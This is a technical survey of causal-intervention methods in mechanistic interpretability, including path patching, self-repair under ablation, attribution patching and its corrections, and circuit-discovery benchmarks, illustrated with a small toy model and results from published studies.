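*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which measures how an attention head, the sender, affects a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of another head, or the final residual stream.

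```
orig = save_activations(run(x_orig))
new  = save_activations(run(x_new))

# only the sender changes; all other heads keep their original outputs
heads = {head: orig[head] for head in all_heads}
heads[sender] = new[sender]
passed = save_activations(run(x_orig, overwrite = heads))[receiver]

# the receiver takes the recorded value, and everything after it recomputes
logits = run(x_orig, overwrite = {receiver: passed})
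effect = outcome(logits) - outcome(run(x_orig))
```

The third run records the input the receiver would get if the sender changed and every other head stayed fixed. The last run inserts this value and measures the effect.

The third run recomputes MLPs and normalisation, so a "direct" path in this method may go through any number of MLPs. In the small model, $B$ is an attention output, and path patching from $A$ to the logits gives −4. If $B$ were an MLP, the same code would recompute it and give −1. Path patching and unembedding are therefore likely to give different results wherever MLPs respond to the sender.

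Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 Small backwards from the output. Their replacement prompts contained three random names. They first took the final residual stream as the receiver and patched every head in turn. Patching three heads, the name movers, markedly lowered the logit difference, and patching two others raised it. They then took the name movers' queries as receivers and found four heads that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Tracing back two more steps, they found heads that detect the repetition, and then heads that supply those with information about the previous token. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. A list of total effects could not have shown this order, because it gives each head's effect but not the path by which it reaches the output.

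### The Hydra experiments

McGrath and colleagues tested whether ablating a layer does at least as much damage as its direct effect implies, as one would expect since later layers also lose an input. Using the Counterfact prompts, they unembedded the output of every attention and MLP layer in their Chinchilla model at the final position and compared the result with the total effect of ablating that layer.

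For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than unembedding implied. The two measures agreed well only in the late layers.

To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and unembedded the outputs of all the others again. When they removed the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Many later MLPs also lowered the top token's logit less after the ablation than in the ordinary run.

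They then added up the changes in direct effect of all the nodes downstream of an ablated layer and called the sum the compensatory effect. In the small model, $B$ contributes 0 before the ablation and 3 after it, so the compensatory effect is +3, the same as Pearl's indirect effect. Comparing this sum with the direct effect of the ablated layer across all prompts gave different pictures at different depths:

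- Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so there was little direct contribution to replace.
- In the middle layers, compensation rose with the size of the direct effect. The relation was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance.
- The last layers had direct effects but few layers after them that could respond.

The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was from prompt to prompt. In the middle layers, the compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. For comparison, $B$ restores 3 of the 4 units that $A$ loses, or 75%. At every layer past 13, the fitted slope was below one, so ablations there still had some total effect.

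### Backup and reduced erasure

The compensatory effect combines two kinds of response. A backup node contributes little in the ordinary run and takes over when another node fails. An erasing node subtracts part of an earlier node's contribution in the ordinary run, and has less to subtract once that contribution is gone. The small model's $B$ is a backup. Replacing its equation with $B = -\tfrac34 A$ makes it an eraser:

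| | Backup, $B = \max(0, 3u - A)$ | Erasure, $B = -\tfrac34 A$ |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ in the clean run | 0 | −3 |
| $B$ after $do(A = 0)$ | 3 | 0 |
| $Y$ in the clean run | 4 | 1 |
| $Y$ after $do(A = 0)$ | 3 | 0 |
| Direct effect of $A$ | −4 | −4 |
| Indirect effect of $A$ | +3 | +3 |
| Total effect of $A$ | −1 | −1 |

All three effects are the same for the backup and the eraser, so the experimenter cannot use them to tell which mechanism is at work. The experimenter can tell from the downstream node's contribution before the ablation, which is zero for the backup and negative for the eraser.

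When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers in Chinchilla, changes in later attention layers mattered more than changes in the MLPs. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from MLPs erasing less. The study's best-known number, 92%, therefore comes from a layer with hardly any backup in the strict sense.

### How much comes from normalisation

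In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads, which are smaller targets than whole layers, in several model families. They used ordinary training text, which is more varied than factual prompts, with up to a million tokens per model. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

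Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they mattered most. Some were in the last layer of models that run attention and MLP in parallel, where no attention or MLP layer remains to respond. Only the final normalisation can be responsible there. With $S$ for its scale before the ablation and $S'$ for its scale afterwards,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

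Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation shrinks the scale so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale amplifies everything else in the stream, which repairs more than a third of the loss. The scale tends to shrink because a head that contributes strongly often writes in the same direction as other components, and an unrelated replacement does not restore the lost length. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, the scale shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

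Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They limited each token's figure to the range 0 to 100% before averaging, and treat the result as a rough indication. They also describe this estimate as about 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Much of the remaining repair came from a few MLP neurons, many of them erasers. In Llama-7B, whose final MLP has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that responded most made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. It was rarely the same neuron from case to case. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

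Self-repair varies greatly between individual tokens. Sometimes it is negligible, and sometimes it exceeds the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improves the prediction. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect on a token did not predict the effect of ablation at all. An average such as "70% restored" therefore should not be used to correct a total effect measured on one prompt.

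Normalisation plays a smaller role under other interventions. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the name movers of GPT-2 Small and found that the known backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the normalisation was frozen. Freezing the backup heads at their ordinary outputs instead lowered the model's logit difference by a further 0.57 (it was 2.57 before any ablation), which is direct evidence that these heads carry out the repair.

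### Why models repair themselves

Ordinary use never removes a head during a forward pass, so it is unclear why training would make a model compensate for a missing one. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause is dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, so self-repair can arise without it. They conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, with an effect similar to dropout, but they did not test this.

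Rushing and Nanda consider a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the remaining error in the residual stream's estimate of the answer. Several heads can perform the same task, and a later head performs it only if an earlier one has not. If an experimenter removes the first head, a later one therefore does the task instead. Rushing and Nanda support this hypothesis with heads that write less of their usual output when it is already present in their input. However, later heads do not seem to compensate for the removal of heads that perform basic operations, such as copying information from the previous token, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

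Two studies from the autumn of 2026 suggest that much of what looks like repair already happens without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjacent layers partly cancelled each other's contributions in five of seven model families. In these families, the cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2, whereas it would be close to 0 for unrelated vectors of the same dimension. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, the pattern was absent early in training and emerged about a fifth of the way through.

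Patrawala and colleagues also scaled one layer's contribution up and down in the next layer's input, and the next layer's opposition grew and shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, particularly early in the network. An ablation in these models thus disturbs a correction that is active on nearly every token. But this layer-by-layer correction can't be the only source of self-repair, because GPT-2 lacks it and still has backup heads.

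Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue more strongly that self-repair is never a reaction. An ablation tests one replacement value, so it cannot distinguish a node that switches on after a failure from one that always responds in proportion to its input. Testing intermediate values can distinguish them. In the small model, lowering $A$ from 4 to 3 moves the eraser from −3 to −2.25 but leaves the backup at 0, because the backup responds only once $A$ falls below 3.

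The researchers ran this kind of test on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their ordinary value to their value on the partner statement, and measured the contributions of 81 downstream components, mostly neurons. The contributions of 68 components changed linearly. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted two further steps fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The researchers call 52 of the 68 components counterweights, because they contributed more to the correct verdict as the signal from the moved neurons weakened.

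The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in these components. They are weaker evidence against backup, because a counterweight is defined only by its slope, and a node that helps a little in the ordinary run and more as another node fails has a slope with the same sign as an eraser's. The researchers also selected components whose output vectors favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, and they tested mainly one task, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about networks in general.

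Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked. This need not contradict the larger figure from Rushing and Nanda, who replaced a head's output with one from unrelated text. Setting a neuron to its value on a closely matched statement is less likely to shrink the residual stream than that replacement is.

### Which measure shows importance

Whether a node with a large direct effect but a small total effect counts as important depends on which measure one trusts. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for the answer lies with the layer that produced it in the intact network or with the nodes that compensate when that layer is removed. They warn against concluding from a weak ablation result that a component is unimportant, and suggest that important components may be the most likely to be protected by such compensation.

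The direct effect can also be a poor measure of a node's importance. It is zero for every node at an earlier token position and close to zero for most early layers, even those whose removal ruins the prediction. It overstates the importance of any node whose contribution a later MLP routinely erases. Ahmad and colleagues found that unembedding becomes less reliable further from the output, and they think this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

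The right measure at the final position seems to depend on what the downstream nodes do in the clean run, so the experimenter needs to look at them before choosing. In the version of the small model with an eraser, $A$ writes 4 but the clean outcome is only 1, so the total effect of −1 fairly describes what $A$ adds. In the version with a backup, $A$ supplies the entire outcome of 4, and the total effect understates its contribution in that run because $B$ would have compensated if $A$ had been removed. When a node both erases and takes over, there is no single right choice.

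Which effect to measure also depends on the purpose of the experiment. In Pearl's drug example, a regulator needs the total effect to know whether a drug helps people under their existing habits, but advising patients on whether to take aspirin with it requires the direct effect with and without aspirin. Likewise, someone who plans to delete a head from a deployed model needs the total effect, which includes self-repair, but explaining how the model reached a particular answer requires knowing what the head contributed to that answer.

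Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about self-repair when the goal is to find circuits, because a circuit only has to include the important nodes, a few nodes matter far more than the rest, and partial repair seldom pushes one of those below the threshold. But the amount of repair varies between heads and can be complete on a narrow set of prompts, so a node near the threshold may end up on the wrong side of it. Gradient-based estimates can also be wrong when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, even about the sign of the small remainder.

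## Estimating total effects for many nodes

Patching all 2.7 billion neuron nodes of a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B would take a month at 1,000 patched runs per second, and that covers only one pair of prompts. Gradients can be used to estimate the effects of all these nodes in three passes through the network. The estimates can be badly wrong, so the experimenter has to know when they fail and check the important ones.

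### Attribution patching

The gradient of the outcome with respect to a node measures how fast the outcome changes as the node's value starts to move. Close to the clean value $a(x)$, the outcome is roughly a linear function of the node:

$$Y(x \mid do(A = a')) \approx Y(x) + (a' - a(x))^\top \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A}\Big|_{A = a(x)}$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. Setting $a' = a(x')$ and subtracting $Y(x)$ gives an estimate of the total effect:

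$$\widehat{TE} = \big(a(x') - a(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A}\Big|_{A = a(x)}$$

Nanda proposed this method for language models in 2022 and named it attribution patching. One forward pass on the clean prompt saves $a(x)$ for every node, and another on the corrupted prompt saves $a(x')$. One backward pass from the clean outcome then gives the gradient at every node. Each node's score is the dot product of its gradient and the difference between its two saved activations. The gradient includes every path from the node to the outcome, so the score estimates the total effect rather than the direct effect.

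In the small model, the clean-prompt outcome $\max(a, 3)$ has a slope of 1 at $a = 4$, so the estimate is $(0 - 4) \times 1 = -4$, while the true total effect is −1. The estimate equals the direct effect here because $B$ is zero in the clean run and stays zero when $A$ changes slightly, so the gradient does not capture the backup.

For the eraser $B = -\tfrac34 A$, the slope is $1 - \tfrac34 = \tfrac14$ and the estimate of −1 is exact. Gradients account for downstream nodes that respond in proportion to a change, but not for nodes that respond only when the change is large.

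### Averaging the gradient

A better estimate uses the gradient along the whole way from the old value to the new one. As $A$ falls from 4 to 0, the slope is 1 until $A$ reaches 3 and 0 after that, so its average is $\tfrac14$. Multiplying by −4 gives −1, the true effect. This works because integrating a slope recovers the total change:

$$TE = \big(a' - a(x)\big)^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A}\Big|_{A = a(x) + \alpha(a' - a(x))}\, d\alpha$$

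The method is called integrated gradients, and in practice a sum over a few steps replaces the integral. It is pointless for a single node, because it takes several forward and backward passes to approximate what one patched run computes exactly. It saves compute only if the same interpolated runs are used to estimate the effects of many nodes.

The usual solution is to interpolate the input. The experimenter blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in, say, five proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients at every node. This corrects for an unrepresentative gradient at the clean prompt, for example where a nonlinear function is flat. But interpolating the input changes the nodes together, along a path that differs from the one in a patching experiment.

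Interpolating inputs fails in the small model. Moving $u$ from 1 to 0 takes $A$ from 4 to 0, but it also lowers the term $3u$ in $B$. At every point, $B = \max(0, 3u - 4u) = 0$, so the slope with respect to $A$ stays at 1 and the estimate is still −4. More steps would not help, because $B$ becomes active only when $A$ is below $3u$, and blended prompts always give $A = 4u$. Interpolating activations instead avoids this problem here, because $A$ can move while $u$ stays at 1.

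Input interpolation has another flaw, which Wu and colleagues set out to correct. Let $a^k$ be a node's value at step $k$ of $K$, and $g^k$ the gradient there. For a node that is a single number, the two scores are

$$\text{integrated gradients:}\quad \frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k$$

$$\text{conductance:}\quad \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

The first formula gives every step equal weight, although the node's value may change very little in some steps and a lot in others. Conductance weights each step's gradient by how much the value changes in that step.

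If an input $x$ rises from 0 to 1, two nodes might add to the outcome separately. The first has the value $y = x^2$ and contributes $\max(0, y - 0.5)$, while the second has the value $x$ and contributes $0.4x$. At $x = 1$, their contributions are 0.5 and 0.4. Integrated gradients give the first node only 0.29, ranking it below the second, because it contributes nothing until $x$ reaches about 0.71. Conductance gives 0.5 and 0.4, which matches the actual contributions.

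Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks nodes correctly when their contributions add up, and that integrated gradients do not always do so. The proof does not cover nodes that affect each other, and in the small model conductance also gives −4.

### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

An overestimate such as −4 does little harm if the experimenter then patches the top-ranked nodes, because patching measures their effects exactly. Underestimating an important node is a bigger problem, because nobody will check it. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these underestimates.

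Gradient estimates can fail when attention is saturated. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, the softmax is nearly flat, so a small change in a query or key hardly alters the weight, but a large change can still alter it a lot. If only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid function of its score. Suppose the sigmoid's input is 6 in the clean run, where the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. A patch that lowers the input by 8 reduces the weight to 0.12, a change of −0.88, but the gradient estimate is $-8 \times 0.0025 = -0.02$.

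Their remedy is to compute this step exactly and approximate only what follows. For a query, the program combines the corrupted query with the clean keys, recalculates the attention weights $\alpha$, and multiplies the change by the gradient at the weights:

$$\widehat{TE} = \big(\alpha_{\text{patched}} - \alpha_{\text{clean}}\big)^\top \frac{\partial Y}{\partial \alpha}$$

Keys need more care because each key affects the attention weights at every later position. An efficient version of the calculation still handles all queries and keys with less compute than two forward passes.

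The other cause is cancellation between paths. Suppose a node has a direct effect of −5 and an indirect effect of +4.5, so its total effect is −0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total effect is $-5 + 4.95 = -0.05$, a tenth of the true size. Self-repair makes such near-cancellations likely in the middle layers.

To break up the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. They call this GradDrop. With $\widehat{TE}_\ell$ for the estimate when layer $\ell$ is blocked, a node's score on one prompt pair is

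$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\widehat{TE}_\ell\big|$$

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers, and one later layer carries the whole indirect effect. Blocking that layer gives 5, blocking the node's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.05. The score is $(5 + 0 + 10 \times 0.05)/11 = 0.5$. It matches the true size only by coincidence, but the node no longer disappears from the ranking.

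Some evidence suggests that cancellation caused the misses. Of the three worst misses among neurons that GradDrop corrected, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as cancellation would imply. The third had no direct effect, so its miss must have another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect paths.

### Estimating, verifying and bounding

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates as a filter in front of exact patching:

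```
a_clean = activations(run(clean))
a_corr  = activations(run(corrupted))
grad    = gradients(outcome, at = a_clean)      # one backward pass

score = {n: dot(a_corr[n] - a_clean[n], grad[n]) for n in nodes}
top   = the 1,000 nodes with the largest absolute score

for n in top:                                   # verification
    exact[n] = outcome(run(clean, overwrite = {n: a_corr[n]})) - y_clean
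```

This leaves open whether a large effect remains among the nodes outside the top 1,000. Patching random subsets of nodes can put a limit on it. Each run patches a set that includes every node with some small probability $p$, so one run provides evidence about all nodes at once. The estimate for a node $n$ compares the runs that patched it with those that did not:

$$\hat I(n) = \text{mean effect of sets with } n \;-\; \text{mean effect of sets without } n$$

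For each remaining node, a $t$-test gives the largest effect consistent with the data at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%. The largest of these values bounds the effect of any node the filter missed. If this bound is too high to be useful, testing more random subsets will lower it, unless one of the remaining nodes has a large effect.

The method assumes that effects add up, but in the small model, patching $A$ has an effect of −1 without $B$ and −4 with it. The sampling estimate for $A$ is therefore $-1 - 3p$, which is −1.03 when $p$ is 0.01 and −2.5 when $p$ is 0.5. Smaller subsets reduce this bias but require more runs.

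Kramár and colleagues tested these methods in 2024 on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the passes each method needed to find and verify the nodes with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives, which included patching nodes in random order, patching random subsets and patching fixed blocks of nodes. The two corrections improved it further on single prompt pairs. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text.

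GradDrop was less useful over many prompt pairs, because cancellation varied from prompt to prompt and mostly averaged out. The AtP* paper therefore recommends using both GradDrop and the softmax correction for a single pair. For a dataset, it recommends only the softmax correction for attention nodes and plain attribution patching for neurons.

These results come from one family of models and concern only the order of the nodes. They are not evidence that a node with an estimated effect of 0.3 has a true effect near 0.3, so any effect size in a conclusion should come from exact patching. The method also works better for small nodes than for large ones. Replacing a whole layer's output changes the residual stream so much that a linear approximation predicts the result poorly. For large nodes, Nanda recommends holding the scale in each normalisation step fixed during the backward pass.

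### Edges and the MIB benchmark

The same expansion works for edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, so it scores all edges with the same three passes. EAP-IG adds integrated gradients. Researchers mostly use these scores to build circuits by keeping the highest-scoring edges and holding all others at their corrupted values.

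The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares methods by the circuits they produce. Its four models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and its tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple choice and school science questions. With $m$ for the mean logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

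where $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every node at its corrupted value. A circuit that behaves like the full model scores 1. MIB tests circuits that contain from 0.1% of the edges up to half of them or more, and summarises the results in two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher counts as better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better.

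Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report scores on MIB's private test data. Averaging them over the eleven combinations of model and task gives:

| Method | Mean CPR | Mean CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, interpolated inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, interpolated activations | 1.30 | 0.09 |

A random ranking has a mean CMD of 0.72. EAP-IG with interpolated inputs scores clearly better than plain EAP on CPR but almost the same on CMD, so its extra passes add little when the goal is a circuit that matches the model.

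Exact patching of every edge was feasible for only three combinations. It scored higher than input-interpolated EAP-IG on one and lower on the other two. Measuring each edge's effect accurately does not guarantee a good circuit, because edges can have different effects together than alone. The best entries in the 2025 competition averaged the scores of several methods, or discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data.

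EAP-IG can have a larger advantage when the nodes are single neurons. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, compared the two methods with each keeping 70% of a model's neurons. When the other 30% were patched, EAP-IG's circuit preserved all of the behaviour and EAP's preserved 89%. When they were set to zero instead, EAP-IG's circuit preserved 24%, while the logit difference for EAP's circuit fell from 1.69 to −0.57, below its value on the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG took nearly twice as much compute to run.

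### Matryoshka attribution

The method now at the top of the MIB leaderboard learns its ranking by gradient descent. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, start with a score $s_i = 0$ for every node and repeat four steps:

1. Pick a random budget $k$, the number of nodes to keep.
2. Turn the scores into weights $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$ between 0 and 1, with the constant $c_k$ chosen so that the weights add up to $k$.
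3. Run the model on the clean prompt, mixing each node's computed value with its corrupted value in the proportions $\alpha_i$ and $1 - \alpha_i$.
4. Adjust the scores to improve the outcome.

The budget $k$ varies during training, so a node needs a high score to keep its clean value when $k$ is small. Training therefore produces a single ranking that contains circuits of every size, each nested inside the next larger one.

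The method is closely related to integrated gradients. All scores are equal at the start, so every node gets the same mixture of clean and corrupted values. The expected first update is therefore an integrated gradient with the average over nodes subtracted. Later updates also depend on which other nodes rank highly. As a result, the final scores only give an order in which to keep nodes. They have no units and do not estimate total effects.

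In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported an average CPR of 5.6 for edges on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A perfect copy of the model would score about 1, but a circuit can score higher. For example, the small model with an eraser has a clean outcome of 1, while a circuit of $A$ alone, with $B$ held at its corrupted value of 0, has an outcome of 4. The circuit's faithfulness is 4 because it leaves out $B$, which opposes the answer. A very high CPR is thus a sign that the circuit favours the correct answer much more strongly than the model does.

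Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR and point out another. The area is measured on a linear scale, so all circuits with up to 1% of the edges account for only 1% of it, and a random ranking scores about 0.25 just because its largest circuits include nearly everything. They add a measure called compactness, the share of prompts on which the circuit's output still favors the correct answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. On compactness, their method scored higher than integrated gradients for some kinds of node and slightly lower for others.

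Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that most of the lead on CPR came from this overshoot. They scored the released Matryoshka circuits made of whole components on MIB's public test data. Over twelve combinations of model and task, the mean CMD was 0.92, compared with 0.24 for their own method, which scores components in sets instead of one at a time. The comparison puts the Matryoshka circuits at a disadvantage, because Arora and colleagues had trained their rankings to maximise the logit difference. A loss that penalised any departure from the full model would presumably give a better CMD.

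Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks. The table gives scores averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, to give small circuits more weight. "Removal" is the share of the behaviour that patching the circuit eliminates, and "specificity" is removal minus the average damage to other tasks.

| Ranking of heads | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
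|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching, by magnitude | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP, by magnitude | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, by magnitude | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Matryoshka | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

Signed exact patching had the highest score on all three measures. Among the signed rankings, plain EAP did better than EAP-IG, although EAP-IG has the higher CPR on MIB's edges. Among the rankings by magnitude, EAP-IG was slightly ahead on removal and faithfulness but behind on specificity. Exact patching was also practical to run, taking 97 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on the slowest task and seconds to minutes on the smaller models. An experimenter therefore rarely needs an approximation for the total effects of whole heads, but may need one for neurons,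 edges or separate token positions.

Relevance-based methods change the gradient by replacing the ordinary rules of backpropagation at awkward operations, for instance by treating the scale in a normalisation step as a constant. This makes the scores from a single backward pass steadier. One of these methods, RelP, can replace integrated gradients in existing code, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that it works well for MIB's edges in Llama 3.1. Another, AttnLRP, ranked components similarly to Matryoshka attribution. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods went wrong mainly on MLP blocks and gave results similar to the stronger ones for attention heads. Their own method still outperformed every baseline they tested on CPR.

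### Variation between prompts

Even exact effects vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every edge of GPT-2 Small on individual prompts and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise.

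Averaging over prompts reduces this noise enough to estimate the score of a single edge. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean in the first case and 10% in the second. Choosing a circuit is harder because many edges have scores close to the cut-off, and small errors determine which of these are included.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement (the bootstrap) and repeated the search on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The mean was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share 72% of their edges.

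The mean was 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Oddly, new data changed the circuit less than resampled data did, perhaps partly because a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and contains only about 63% of the originals. The paraphrase result also seems to conflict with the nearly separate circuits that Wu and colleagues found for different templates. Both results could be true if each dataset mixes several phrasings, since the average over a mixture can be stable even when no single phrasing uses the resulting circuit.

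Changing the method altered the circuits far more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the overlap between circuits from different settings and the most typical circuit fell as low as 0.07. But these circuits were poor. On the indirect object task, they had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Poor circuits are likely to differ from each other, so the low overlap is weak evidence about how stable a faithful circuit would be.

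Taking absolute values before averaging, as Kramár and colleagues do for their estimates, stops real effects of opposite sign from cancelling, but it also stops noise from cancelling. Suppose a node has no effect on any prompt, and its estimates have normally distributed errors with standard deviation $s$. Over 100 prompts, the signed average will typically be within about $0.1s$ of zero, but the average of the absolute values will be about $0.8s$, and adding prompts will not reduce it. A noisy but irrelevant node can therefore outrank a node with a small, consistent effect.

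Another drawback of ignoring signs is that rankings by magnitude did worse than signed rankings on every measure in the table above. But those measures reward nodes that support the answer, and someone looking for nodes that oppose it also needs the negative scores. Saving the signed score for each prompt makes it possible to rank nodes by either signed score or magnitude later.

Some methods are designed to find stable circuits. Wu and colleagues compared circuits from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts and found that those identified with conductance overlapped at least as much as those identified with EAP-IG, and were similarly faithful. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search on many randomly thinned copies of a dataset, keeps only the components that appear often enough, and leaves borderline ones undecided. Its circuits for image classifiers were highly stable across 40 random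 seeds, though a circuit can be stable because it leaves out every uncertain component.

### What to report

A reader can judge an estimated effect only with some information about the estimate:

- the method, the number of interpolation steps, and whether they run through inputs or activations;
- the signed mean effect, its standard error across prompts and the spread of individual prompts;
- whether absolute values were taken before or after averaging;
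- exact effects for every node that the conclusions mention;
- an upper bound on the effects of the nodes that were never patched;
- for a circuit, the mean Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and how the circuit changes with other reasonable settings.

The exact effects should come from prompts that were not used to choose the nodes. A node can rank highly partly by luck, and its measured effect on the same prompts will then be too large. Méloux and colleagues suggest a minimum Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. They stress that this threshold is tentative, and their own bootstrap average is well below it.

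## Interactions between nodes, and why noising and denoising disagree

In the small model, noising $A$ lowers the outcome by 1 and denoising it raises the outcome by 4. Both are total effects of $A$, but they differ because the rest of the network is in a different state on each prompt. In statistics, an interaction is the part of an effect that depends on the state of other variables. In GPT-2 Small, interactions are large enough that one attention head ranks second of 144 under denoising and 142nd under noising.

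### Four runs

Measuring an interaction takes four runs, one for each combination of prompt and value of $A$:

| | $A = 4$ | $A = 0$ | Effect of $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt | 4 | 0 | 4 |

From here on, a drop in the outcome under noising counts as positive, so a node that supports the answer scores positively in both directions. The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect:

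$$\text{INT} = \big[Y(1) - Y(1 \mid do(A = a(0)))\big] - \big[Y(0 \mid do(A = a(1))) - Y(0)\big]$$

$$= (4 - 3) - (4 - 0) = -3$$

The −3 comes from $B$, which is 3 in the run where the prompt is clean and $A = 0$, and 0 in the other three runs.

The same runs split the prompt effect into three parts. Changing the whole prompt from corrupted to clean raises the outcome from 0 to 4. Changing only $A$ raises it by 4, and changing everything except $A$ raises it by 3:

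$$\underbrace{4}_{\text{denoising } A} + \underbrace{3}_{\text{everything but } A} \underbrace{-\,3}_{\text{interaction}} = 4$$

Without an interaction the outcome would have risen by 7.

Authors differ on which effect they call the "natural indirect effect". Pearl's definition keeps the prompt at its baseline, so it gives the denoising effect when the corrupted prompt is the baseline. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele in using the name for the noising effect. It calls the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect" because that effect leaves out the interaction. "Noising" and "denoising" are less ambiguous names.

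### AND and OR

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the disagreement with logic gates. Suppose the outcome is 1 when a two-input gate is on. Both inputs are on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one. The table also includes a plain sum for comparison.

| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 |

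An AND gate needs both inputs, so corrupting either one breaks it, and restoring only one when both are corrupted has no effect. An OR gate needs only one input, so corrupting just one has no effect, and restoring either one when both are corrupted repairs it. The small model is a graded OR gate, since $A + \max(0, 3u - A)$ equals the larger of $A$ and $3u$.

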